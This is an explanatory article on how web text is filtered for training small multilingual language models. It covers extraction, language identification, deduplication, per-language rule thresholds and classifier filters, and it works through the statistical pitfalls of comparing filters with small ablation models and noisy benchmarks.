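# Quality filtering of web text for small multilingual language models: methods, choices and effects on benchmark results

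## How web text is filtered before training

Quality filtering is the step in preparing a language model's training text where developers decide which documents to keep. Most of the text comes from the web, and much of the web is poor training material, such as menus, cookie notices, lists of keywords and spam. Developers therefore discard a large part of what they collect, sometimes nine documents in ten. They designed the best-known methods using English text, and researchers have only recently begun to test in controlled experiments whether those methods also help models in languages such as German, Arabic and Danish.

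Most public work starts with data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web about once a month and gives the results away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 TiB uncompressed.

### From web page to token

A crawled page is HTML, code in which the article sits among navigation bars and styling. Common Crawl offers it in two forms: WARC files with the full HTML, and WET files with plain text that a simple tool has already extracted. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how the company Hugging Face built FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They found too much menu text in the WET files, and a model performed better when trained on text they extracted from the WARC files with trafilatura, an open-source program. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared extraction methods by scoring models on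 CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect score. Models trained on text from trafilatura scored 24.5, those trained on text from a faster program called resiliparse scored 24.1, and those trained on the WET files scored 20.7.

The two better extractors produce different corpora, even though those scores are similar. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three extractors over the same English pages and applied the same filters to the output. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. Pooling the survivors increased the number of tokens by up to 71% (58% after another round of deduplication) without lowering benchmark scores. The benefit grew when they started with fewer raw pages, which suggests that languages with little text have the most to gain, though the experiment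 did not include any. *AICC* (2025) replaces the extraction rules with a trained model, which also had a measurable effect on the language model trained on the extracted text.

Next comes language identification. A small classifier assigns each document a language and a confidence score. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues kept documents with an English score of at least 0.65, and about 40% of all documents passed. The other 60% became the raw material of FineWeb2, which covers 1,868 pairs of language and script. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, explain why a single threshold would not do there: confidence runs lower for a language with a close relative. They set the threshold for each language at

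max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}},

with both statistics computed over the confidence scores of that language's documents.

Mirrors and aggregators put the same text at many web addresses, and deduplication removes the extra copies. Both FineWeb corpora use MinHash, which finds near-copies without comparing every pair of documents in full. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words, applies 112 hash functions to the runs, and stores the smallest value from each function. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals *s*, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. MinHash splits the 112 values into 14 buckets of 8, and two documents count as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one bucket. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% for *s* = 0.5,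 77% for 0.75 and more than 99.9% for 0.9. Both corpora keep one document from each cluster of duplicates.

More deduplication does not always produce a better model. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, 4 trillion tokens remained and the model hardly improved. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model. In one crawl from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived deduplication across crawls was worse training data than the text that was removed. FineWeb2 deduplicates across crawls but records how many copies each document had, so that its builders can later repeat some documents according to that count, a step they call rehydration.

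A rule-based filter then removes documents based on features that can be counted. FineWeb removes a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These two rules and a third, on duplicated lines, removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. FineWeb2 recalculates such thresholds for each language.

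Researchers on multilingual filtering usually start with a base corpus of crawled text that has already been extracted and sorted by language. They then filter it further, typically with a quality classifier, a trained model that gives every document a score. They rank the documents by score and keep the highest-scoring ones. The share of documents they keep is the retention rate, so a "90th percentile" filter has a retention rate of 10%.

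Last, a tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens. Tokenizers differ in how compactly they encode a given language, and the main studies use different ones (GPT-2's for FineWeb and Gemma's for FineWeb2), so token counts from different papers are only roughly comparable. The order of the earlier steps varies. Deduplication takes a lot of compute and usually comes last of these, but the FineWeb2 team deduplicated before filtering so that each filtering experiment would measure the dataset in its final state.

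### Testing a filter on a small model

To test whether a filter helps, researchers train models with and without it, keeping the architecture, settings and token budget the same. These are called ablation runs. The token budget is the total number of tokens in a run, including repeats. An epoch is one pass over the filtered corpus, so a run takes more than one epoch if its token budget exceeds the size of the corpus.

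These test models are small. Most have between 1 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), usually near the bottom of that range. FineWeb's test models had 1.71 billion parameters and FineWeb2's had 1.46 billion. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), the source of much of the evidence on languages other than English, used models with 1 billion.

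Researchers test filters on small models mainly because they take less compute to train. In the DataComp-LM experiments, a model with 1.4 billion parameters took 240 hours on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, while one with 6.9 billion took 3,700 hours, partly because it also trained on more tokens. A filtering study needs dozens of runs. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 models and used about 80,000 chip-hours. Messmer and colleagues used about 152,000, including the time spent processing their documents.

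Testing data on much smaller models saves more money but gives less reliable results. Li and colleagues prepared data in ten ways and compared the resulting scores at several model sizes with those at 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.838 for models of 412 million parameters, 0.956 at 1.4 billion and 0.982 at 2.8 billion, so the 1.4-billion models gave most of the agreement at about a fifteenth of the cost. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets and found that a ranking at 150 million parameters picked the better of two datasets for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, which is useful for a first look.

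Benchmark scores are noisy even for models with 1 billion parameters. When Magnusson and colleagues repeated runs with different random seeds (which set the model's starting values and the order of the data), the standard deviation reached 2 percentage points of accuracy for some datasets. Messmer and colleagues ran each experiment with only one seed, so a one-point lead on a single benchmark in their tables is weak evidence, and a lead that recurs across benchmarks and languages is much stronger.

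A more difficult objection is to holding everything but the data constant. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that each dataset has its own best training settings, which a developer would tune before a large run. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on an English corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. Slightly increasing the learning rate (the size of each training step) reversed which version performed better. They recommend running small tests at a very low learning rate, which brought the ranking of 23 datasets into close agreement with that of tuned 1-billion-parameter models (a rank correlation above 0.95). Li and colleagues had reported in *DataComp-LM* that gains from better data were largely independent of such settings. Effect size probably explains the disagreement, since a large improvement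 in the data should survive a change of learning rate but a narrow win may not. Messmer and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so their narrow wins may not hold at other rates.

### The English precedents

Two English datasets from 2024 set the pattern for later work. For the first, FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, grade 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, using a prompt that focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept documents with a grade of 3 or more. This reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

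They then trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens of each version. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The cut-off at 3 was a compromise between results on tests like these and results on others such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

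A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on plain FineWeb scored about 33% after 350 billion. The best-known claim about FineWeb-Edu, which Messmer and colleagues repeat in roughly this form, is that 38 billion of its tokens are as useful for training as 350 billion unfiltered ones. That is too broad, because the result holds for only one benchmark and FineWeb had already been deduplicated and filtered with rules. Penedo and colleagues themselves compared FineWeb-Edu with Matrix, another public corpus, which needed 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score.

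The second precedent is DCLM-Baseline, the dataset from *DataComp-LM*. Its classifier was fastText, a simple program that uses words and pairs of neighbouring words and runs quickly on ordinary processors. It was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, taken from the instructions and answers in OpenHermes 2.5 and from popular posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The other half were random web documents. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of the crawl that scored highest.

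At 1.4 billion parameters, this filter raised the CORE score from 27.5 to 30.2, the best result among the seven kinds of filter tested. Asking a language model whether each document was useful gave 28.6. The choice of positive examples had a large effect. In 7-billion-parameter models, instructions and forum posts gave 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia articles and 37.5 for a mixture like the one behind GPT-3. Looser filters gave lower scores, with 39.8 at a retention rate of 15% and 38.7 at 20%.

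### Why other languages need their own tests

Neither recipe transfers unchanged to other languages, most obviously because they have much less text. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites, found English on 49.7% of sites with a known content language in June 2026, against 6.1% for Spanish and 6.0% for German. FineWeb2 holds about 108 billion tokens of Danish by Messmer and colleagues' count, less than a hundredth of the English in FineWeb. A filter that keeps a tenth of the Danish documents would leave about 11 billion tokens. Of the 1,868 pairs of language and script in FineWeb2, only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. For 70% of all pairs, most of the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia, so a quality filter has little variety to select from.

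Good examples are also scarcer in languages other than English. DCLM-Baseline's classifier used English instructions and forum posts as good examples, but a word-based classifier needs examples in the language it will filter. Messmer and colleagues had to assemble theirs from multilingual exam questions and chat datasets. The more carefully curated of their two collections had too little Danish material to train a classifier.

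The tools that come before the filter are also weaker. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers label web text in 109 languages and tested eight language identifiers on it and on five older test sets. No identifier did well across all kinds of text, and the older sets overstated accuracy on web pages for many languages. Examples in Common Crawl's announcement, *CommonLID* (2026), include a French list of holiday-rental ratings labelled Maltese and a Chinese bibliography entry labelled Hebrew. Such mistakes do little harm to a French corpus, but mislabelled text can make up most of a small one. According to Penedo and colleagues, misplaced text from a larger related language sometimes accounts for more than 90% of what an identifier assigns to a small language. Many steps also require software that splits text into words, and Chinese, Japanese and many Southeast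 Asian languages do not mark word boundaries with spaces.

It is harder to tell whether a filter has worked in languages other than English. The FineWeb2 team found that 84 of the 197 benchmark tasks it examined in nine languages gave a usable signal for small models. Many of the 197 were machine translations from English, some with English words left in. Messmer and colleagues could report results on 15 benchmarks for Chinese but only three for Danish.

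### A worked example in German

German is in the middle of this range, with far less text than English but enough for strict filtering. Messmer and colleagues count 973 billion tokens in the German part of FineWeb2, using Mistral's tokenizer. Keeping 10% of the documents with their best classifier leaves 119 billion tokens, or 12% of the total, because the documents it selects are longer than average. Another of their classifiers leaves only 63 billion tokens at the same retention rate.

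They then trained two models on 119 billion tokens each. The filtered run covers about one epoch of its corpus, although rehydration repeats some documents within that epoch. The unfiltered run covers about an eighth of its corpus. Because both models train on the same number of tokens, a difference in their scores reflects which text they were trained on, plus some random variation from the seed.

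In French, the filter leaves 89 billion tokens, so the same training budget amounts to about 1.3 epochs. This budget is also a poor guide to the far longer runs used to train finished models. Li and colleagues trained one English model of about a billion parameters on 4.3 trillion tokens. A German model with that budget would have to go through the 119 billion filtered tokens about 36 times.

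## Setting up a small-model test that can tell filters apart

Models trained on text from different quality filters often score within a point or two of each other on a benchmark, and a small model's score can vary that much even with the same filter. The value of a result therefore depends on what the researchers held constant, which benchmarks they used and how much noise they measured.

### Changing only the filter

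An ablation run should change only the filter. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the nine test languages, because in a shared model a change to the Thai data might alter the Swahili scores. Testing each version of the data therefore required nine models.

The tokenizer has to stay the same too, because it determines how much text a token budget covers. If one tokenizer averages 2 tokens per Danish word and another averages 2.5, the same budget covers 25% more words with the first.

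Messmer and colleagues gave every run batches of 1.6 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.0008. They rehydrated both the filtered and unfiltered corpora, because repeating some documents in only the filtered ones might by itself have improved their results.

### Equal budgets and equal corpora

Even with all this held constant, the filtered corpora differ in size, as they did in German. At a retention rate of 10%, the six classifiers that Messmer and colleagues tried on French left between 43 and 132 billion tokens. Training a model on 119 billion tokens takes 2.8 passes through the smallest corpus but less than one through the largest. In one experiment, they cut the budget to 30 billion tokens, the size of the smallest filtered corpus, so that no model repeated its text.

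All of these are equal-budget comparisons, meaning that every model trains on the same number of tokens. They show which text is better per token, which a developer needs to know if they will run out of compute before they run out of text. In an equal-corpus comparison, every filter would be applied to the same crawl, and each model would train once on everything its filter kept. That is closer to the situation of a developer who has enough compute to train on every available document and is deciding whether to discard some.

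A filter can win when both models train on the same number of tokens but lose when each model makes one pass over its corpus. One of the filters reduces FineWeb2's 108 billion Danish tokens to 71 billion. With equal budgets of 119 billion tokens, the unfiltered run covers 1.1 epochs and the filtered run 1.7. With one pass over each corpus, the filtered model would train on a third fewer tokens than the unfiltered one. Messmer and colleagues' main results come from equal budgets, so they do not show whether a Danish developer with compute to spare should filter at all.

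An equal token budget is hard to fill when the corpus is small. When Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, kept only 10% of the Arabic documents, they had to repeat the text ten times to reach 103 billion tokens. The resulting score reflects the repetition as well as the filter.

### Choosing benchmarks: FineTasks

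Many benchmarks are no use for small models, which may score at chance or have scores that vary widely from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) to the next. Hugging Face's 2024 blog post *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes a systematic way to find the usable ones. The team collected 185 tasks in Chinese, French, Arabic, Russian, Thai, Hindi, Turkish, Swahili and Telugu. It then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, drawn from five public web datasets, and tested them at regular intervals. The project trained 49 models and used 73,000 chip-hours.

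The team judged each task on four properties:

- Scores should rise during training. The rank correlation between training step and score had to average at least 0.5 across the runs.
- Noise should be low. The team trained four more models per language with different random seeds and took the standard deviation of their scores at each step. The mean score at 30 billion tokens had to be more than 20 times the average of these deviations, except on tasks where the model writes its own answer.
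- Some model should score clearly above chance.
- The order of the datasets should be stable. The team compared the ranking at each checkpoint with the next using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by all pairs. With five datasets there are ten pairs, so one reversal gives 0.8. The team ignored the first 15 billion tokens, where the order was too erratic.

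After also checking that each language had a mix of task types, the team kept 96 tasks and named the collection FineTasks. (The 84 tasks used for FineWeb2 came from a later round of the same exercise.)

The noise threshold is loose. A task with a mean score of 33% passes if its standard deviation between seeds is below 1.65 points, and many differences between filters are smaller than that. The ratio is also a poor measure of whether a task separates one dataset from another, since a task on which every model scores 60% can pass easily.

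A task that was reliable in one language could be unreliable in another. XWinograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, worked well in Russian but failed the criteria in French. This matters for Danish and German, which were not among the nine languages. Messmer and colleagues used FineTasks for French, Chinese and Arabic, but for German and Danish they chose tasks similar to those in FineTasks.

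### The cloze format

Researchers usually test large models on multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D, checking which letter the model gives the highest probability. Small models with little training have mostly not learned to connect each letter with the text beside it, so they score about 25% even when they would give the text of the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Hugging Face suspected the same problem in some finished models. Several that specialised in one language, such as Sarvam-2B for Telugu, did well at generating text but often scored close to chance on knowledge and reasoning questions in this format.

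In the cloze format the model sees only the question. The researchers compute how probable the model finds the text of each answer as a continuation, and count the question as correct if the right answer comes first. Longer answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers usually correct for length, for example with

score(*a*) = log P(*a* | question) / number of characters in *a*.

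Suppose a 10-character answer has a log-probability of −8 and a 4-character answer has −5. The short answer scores higher until each log-probability is divided by the answer's length in characters, which gives −0.8 for the long answer and −1.25 for the short one.

Messmer and colleagues used the cloze format for all their multiple-choice tests outside English, with no worked examples in the prompt. Hugging Face used it to select tasks, then switched to answer letters to compare large finished models. Cloze and letter scores on the same benchmark are not comparable.

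### Average rank, worked through for Danish

Messmer and colleagues combine scores from several benchmarks into an average rank. They rank the models by score on each benchmark, giving the best model rank 1 and tied models the mean of their positions. They then average each model's ranks across benchmarks, so a lower average is better.

Danish is the smallest case, with three benchmarks and four datasets: the unfiltered corpus and three versions filtered by classifiers that score documents in different ways. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on 119 billion tokens, with the rank in brackets.

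| Dataset | ARC | HellaSwag | Belebele | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 28.2 (1) | 49.5 (1) | 33.33 (1) | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 26.5 (3) | 48.5 (2) | 32.89 (2.5) | 2.50 |
| fastText | 27.3 (2) | 47.5 (3.5) | 31.89 (4) | 3.17 |
| Unfiltered | 25.6 (4) | 47.5 (3.5) | 32.89 (2.5) | 3.33 |

The winner in the first row appears to lead on every benchmark, but its 0.4-point lead on Belebele, a reading test with 900 questions, is smaller than the sampling error. It answered 300 questions correctly, and the two runners-up answered 296 each. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.6 percentage points for 33% and 900 questions. For the difference between two models, it would be about 2.2 points if their errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice because both models answer the same questions.

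Average rank doesn't show this, because a lead of four questions counts as much as a lead of forty. One more correct answer on HellaSwag and one more on Belebele would have moved the unfiltered corpus's average rank from 3.33 to 3.00, ahead of fastText. If the four datasets were equally good and the three benchmarks independent, one dataset would still come first on all three about one time in 16. Across all five languages and both token budgets, the cosine-similarity filter that won in Danish came last of seven, just behind the unfiltered data.

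An average rank also depends on which other models are in the ranking. Messmer and colleagues published one comparison of retention rates with 13 entries and then a fuller version that added six cosine-similarity filters. The best filter's average rank went from 8.85 to 11.73, although its scores had not changed. Two middling filters swapped places, with average ranks of 11.95 and 11.97 in the first version and 16.09 and 15.40 in the second.

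Researchers use ranks anyway because benchmarks have very different scales. In the German results, scores are mostly between 5% and 8% on Mintaka, where the model writes the answer, while accuracy is around 65% on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. A large swing on one test would strongly affect a plain average. The FineWeb2 paper instead rescales each score using (score − chance) / (1 − chance), so 33% on a four-option test becomes 10.7%. It averages the rescaled scores within each type of task and then averages across types. Unlike ranks, the result shows how large a lead is.

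More benchmarks help whichever method is used. In Chinese, the best filter beat the unfiltered corpus on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. This is much less likely to be due to luck than the Danish result, even considering that all 15 scores come from the same two models.

### How far a change of seed moves the score

The standard error above covers only the choice of questions. Training also adds noise, and so does the classifier, because it learns from a random sample of good and ordinary documents. Turki and colleagues measured the classifier's noise by drawing a new sample, filtering again and training a new 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

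| Language | Unfiltered | Filtered, first sample | Filtered, second sample | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 0.3 |
| Chinese | 40.2 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 0.1 |
| French | 39.5 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 36.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |

In Arabic, the filter does slightly worse than no filter with one sample and slightly better with the other. In Spanish, Turki and colleagues report that a classifier trained on many languages beat one Spanish-only classifier by 1.0 points and the other by only 0.2.

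The French shift came from XWinograd, where accuracy fell from 65.1% to 59.0% while the average of the other seven benchmarks stayed at 37.4%. All the published French XWinograd scores are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so the fall amounts to five questions. Hugging Face had rejected this benchmark for French. Turki and colleagues also retrained the language model on the same French text with a new seed, which moved the average by 0.3 points, again almost entirely because of XWinograd. They conclude that the classifier's sample causes more instability than the training run does, but in French that conclusion depends on a difference of three answers. On the other seven benchmarks, filtering gained about 1.4 points with either seed.

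The four shifts have a root mean square of about 0.6 points. This figure is rough because it comes from four pairs of runs, but it suggests that if each filter is run only once, a lead of less than about one point in the average should be treated as unproven.

Most of the evidence on multilingual filters comes from single runs. Turki and colleagues say this is true of their main results. Messmer and colleagues defend using a single seed by citing the compute required and earlier work that found little variation between seeds. A run of 119 billion tokens took them about 1,100 chip-hours. Two extra seeds for each of the four Danish models would have taken about 8,800 chip-hours, or 6% of what the whole project used.

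The last few checkpoints of a single run can also be used to estimate the noise, which takes less compute than repeating the run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 English models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores differed a lot between these runs also tended to have scores that varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). On the harder half of ARC, scores for the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter run covered a range of 1.7 points. A researcher with one run per filter can therefore report the spread over each run's final checkpoints and average their scores to reduce the noise.

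### Do small runs pick the right data for larger ones?

A small-model test is useful only if the ranking of filters holds in larger models. Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to check this. It contains 1,050 English models, trained on 25 datasets at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of dataset pairs in which the same dataset does better at the small size and at 1 billion parameters. Random guessing would get about half of the 300 pairs right. The 150-million-parameter models reached 80%, which means about 60 wrong choices.

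The average hides large differences between benchmarks. Very small models were enough to predict the winner on the easier half of ARC, while HellaSwag took far more compute, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was close to useless at every size below the target. A benchmark predicts well if the datasets' scores are far apart or if repeated runs agree closely. Heineman and colleagues combine these two properties in a ratio. They divide the gap between the best and worst datasets' scores by the standard deviation over the last checkpoints, each relative to the mean score. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither part predicted it well alone. It is a better guide for choosing between filters than Hugging Face's ratio, which uses the mean score as its numerator instead of the gap between datasets.

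Magnusson and colleagues also made very small models more useful by recording the probability that each model gave to the right answer, instead of counting correct answers. This raised decision accuracy from roughly chance to 80% on two programming tests, but did not help on two mathematics tests. For models close to the target size, ordinary accuracy was the better guide. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several model sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at one size.

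Later work has mostly looked for better measures on the same 25 datasets. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) uses models with under 100 million parameters to rank the datasets for a target model with 1.2 billion. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests measures that need no benchmark, on the grounds that accuracy in such small models is noisy or at chance and that loss (prediction error) on general text is a poor substitute.

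Wang and colleagues extend their objection to uniform training settings to DataDecide. In their own experiments, which took more than 20,000 training runs, small models' rankings at ordinary learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with those of larger models tuned for each dataset. They explain why very low rates do better with an approximation for a single training step at learning rate η:

change in test loss ≈ −η (*g*ₜ · *g*) + (η²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*.

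Here *g* is the gradient of the loss on the training text, *g*ₜ is the gradient on the test text, and *H* describes the curvature of the test loss. The first term is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at higher rates it can reverse the order of two datasets whose first terms are close.

For multilingual filtering, the DataDecide results are mainly a reason not to test on models much below 1 billion parameters. They don't establish whether a ranking at 1 billion holds in larger models, because DataDecide includes none, and all its datasets are English. Wang and colleagues tested their remedy only on runs that never repeat a document, and they describe extending it to several epochs as an open problem. This matters here because training on strictly filtered text in smaller languages nearly always requires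 several epochs.

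## Rule-based filters and their settings for each language

Most pipelines run rule-based filters before any trained classifier, because counting words and punctuation marks takes far less compute than running a model on every page. Many of the rules come from two English projects, FineWeb and DeepMind's 2021 language model Gopher. Penedo and colleagues reused most of these rules for FineWeb2 and focused on adjusting the limits for each language. In the table, an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and stop words are very common words such as "the" and "of".

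| Feature of the document | Limit in FineWeb2 |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Symbols | at most 0.1 per word |
| Lines with bullet points | at most 90% |
| Lines with an ellipsis | at most 30% |
| Characters in duplicate lines | at most 10% |
| Stop words | at least 2, from a separate list for each language |
| Average word length | minimum and maximum vary by language |
| Share of words that are not alphabetic | maximum varies by language |
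| Lines without end punctuation | maximum varies by language |
| Number of lines per word | maximum varies by language |
| Repeated lines and n-grams | maximum shares vary by language |

### Where English limits go wrong

Gopher's rules require an average word length between 3 and 10 characters. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so the filter would remove nearly all Chinese text that has been correctly split into words. If the text is split only at spaces, whole clauses count as words, and the filter could remove the same page for exceeding the maximum length or for falling short of Gopher's 50-word minimum. German has a milder version of the problem because it writes compounds as one word. "Health insurance", for example, is the 19-letter word "Krankenversicherung".

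Thai writers rarely end sentences with punctuation, so FineWeb's rule on lines that end in punctuation would remove much ordinary Thai prose. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines existing web corpora, starts from FineWeb2's limits but accepts Arabic documents with no end punctuation, because informal Arabic web pages often have none. It applies stricter limits to languages in Latin script.

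Penedo and colleagues tried the English limits unchanged on their nine test languages, the ones FineTasks covers. They divided the rules into three groups. They did not train any models with the English limits for two of the groups, because a single rule would have removed more than 75% of the text in at least one language, or because the rules would have removed nothing. Only the repetition rules were usable without changes.

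FineWeb2 collected word tokenizers for as many languages as possible and used a language family tree to assign a related language's tokenizer to the rest. Sicilian and Neapolitan, for example, use the Italian tokenizer.

### Language identification in FineWeb2

The team compared two language identifiers, GlotLID and the one used for FineWeb, by training models on the documents each selected. GlotLID led to better models in languages with a lot of text and slightly worse ones in languages with little. The team chose GlotLID because it has labels for 1,880 languages instead of 176, distinguishes between scripts of the same language, and has extra labels for garbled text that would otherwise end up in some language's corpus.

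To find good confidence thresholds, Penedo and colleagues tested several for each language by training models on 30 billion tokens. Their scores are averages, rescaled so that 0 means chance. In Swahili, a threshold of 0.3 removed 64% of the documents and raised the score from 8.8 to 10.9. In Arabic, the best threshold was 0.9, which removed only 5%. The threshold from their formula falls in the best-scoring range for seven of the nine languages, but it is too low for Chinese and too high for Hindi.

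The evidence for the exact thresholds is weaker than this suggests. In Turkish, removing 5.0% of the documents gave a score of 10.3, removing 6.1% gave 9.3, and removing 6.6% gave 10.2. Changing about 1% of the data is unlikely to move the score by a whole point in each direction, so the differences between neighbouring thresholds are probably mostly noise. The Swahili result is more convincing because the three strictest settings all scored well above the unfiltered text.

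### Stop words and limits from each language's own statistics

A page with no stop words is often a list of keywords or is labeled with the wrong language. To build the stop-word lists, Penedo and colleagues counted words in each language's Wikipedia, or in GlotLID's training text if the language had no Wikipedia. They kept every word above a set frequency instead of a fixed number of words, because some languages have several common words where English has one, such as German "der", "die" and "das" for "the". They also removed numbers and symbols, and lowered the frequency threshold if fewer than eight words remained.

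This method first failed on Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. After language identification and the stop-word filter, the Dagbani corpus still held 2 terabytes of text, most of it English and German. The filter had removed very little because the stop-word list contained many English words. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy English articles to translate later, and the team had counted the words in those articles as Dagbani. After the team removed the English articles and made a new list, the filter rejected more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text.

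The team compared four methods for setting the limits that vary by language. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the English limit on average word length is 10 characters. Suppose also that average word length has a mean and median of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 across English documents, and a mean and median of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.2 across German documents.

- MeanStd keeps the limit equally far from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The English limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the German one is 6 + 2.5 × 2.2 = 11.5.
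- MedianRatio multiplies the limit by the ratio of the medians, which gives 10 × 6/5 = 12.
- Quantile removes the same share of documents in both languages. If 2% of English documents exceed 10, the German limit is the value that 2% of German documents exceed.
- 10Tail ignores the English limit and chooses the value that removes 10% of the reference documents.

Penedo and colleagues calculated each limit once from crawled text and once from Wikipedia. They excluded combinations that removed too much text or none, and included a run without the filter for each group of rules, giving 23 versions to test. Testing these in nine languages meant training 207 models, each on 29 billion tokens. The table shows the method they chose for each group, with average ranks across the nine languages (lower is better).

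| Group of rules | Versions ranked | Rank without filter | Chosen method | Its rank | Text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb: punctuation and lines | 8 | 7.00 | 10Tail, from Wikipedia | 3.00 | 40% |
| Gopher: words and symbols | 8 | 6.33 | Quantile, from Wikipedia | 3.22 | 47% |
| Gopher: repetition | 7 | 6.22 | MeanStd, from crawled text | 2.22 | 26% |

The unfiltered text ranked last in every group, which is good evidence for using the rules. The evidence for choosing one method over another is much weaker. If eight versions were equally good, the difference between any two versions' average ranks over nine languages would still have a standard deviation of about 1.2 places. In the first group, 10Tail led Quantile by only 0.56 places. Adapted limits were compared directly with English limits only for the repetition rules, where the adapted limits led by two places, about twice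 the corresponding standard deviation.

According to *FineWeb 2*, the documentation Hugging Face published with the code, the team also dropped FineWeb's rule on short lines and left out the rules from C4, an earlier English corpus from Google, because they seemed to lower scores in other languages.

*DCAD-2000* (2025) instead replaces hand-set limits with anomaly detection, which removes documents whose statistics are unusual for the dataset. Its results come from fine-tuning existing language models, so they are weaker evidence about training a model from scratch. The method also depends on most of the text being good. In the first Dagbani corpus, where most of the text was not real Dagbani, it would have treated the real Dagbani as anomalous.

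### An extra filter for small languages

An identifier that does well on a balanced test can still produce a very impure corpus for a small language. If *x* is the language's true share of the crawl, *r* the share of its documents that the identifier finds, and *f* the share of all other documents that it wrongly assigns to the language, then

precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*).

If a language makes up one document in 100,000, then with *r* = 95% and *f* = 0.1%, precision is about 0.9%. More than 99 of every 100 documents in that language's corpus are therefore in other languages.

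Penedo and colleagues listed distinctive words for each language, counting a word as distinctive if at least 85% of its occurrences across all languages were in that one. If more than 10% of the sampled documents in a language contained none of its listed words, they removed the documents without one, but kept those whose web address pointed to the language, for instance with "naija" for Nigerian Pidgin. About a third of some 1,900 languages exceeded the 10% threshold.

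Native speakers then checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages. After filtering, the share of documents in the right language rose from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, which is spoken in Iran, and only from 1.8% to 4.1% for Moroccan Arabic.

### How rehydration weights are chosen

In its final step, the FineWeb2 team used the number of copies of each document, recorded during deduplication, to decide how often to repeat it. An earlier English dataset had repeated documents more often the more copies they had, but Penedo and colleagues found that the most-copied documents were generally worse. To find better weights, they first trained separate models on groups of documents with different numbers of copies. They then found that the share of each group removed by their filtering rules agreed closely with those results and took less compute to measure.

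The rules removed an above-average share of both French documents with no copies and those with very many, but a smaller share of those in between. Most other languages the team checked had a similar pattern, though the best range of copies depended on the size of the corpus.

The group with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, meaning that each of its documents appears ten times. Every group with a removal rate above the overall rate gets a weight of 1. For the rest, the team interpolates. If it does so linearly, the weight is

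*w* = 1 + 9 (*R* − *r*) / (*R* − *r*ₘᵢₙ),

where *r* is the group's removal rate, *R* the overall rate and *r*ₘᵢₙ the lowest rate of any group. With an overall rate of 50% and a lowest rate of 30%, a group at 40% gets a weight of 5.5. Rehydration thus applies the same rules a second time, now to decide which surviving documents to repeat.

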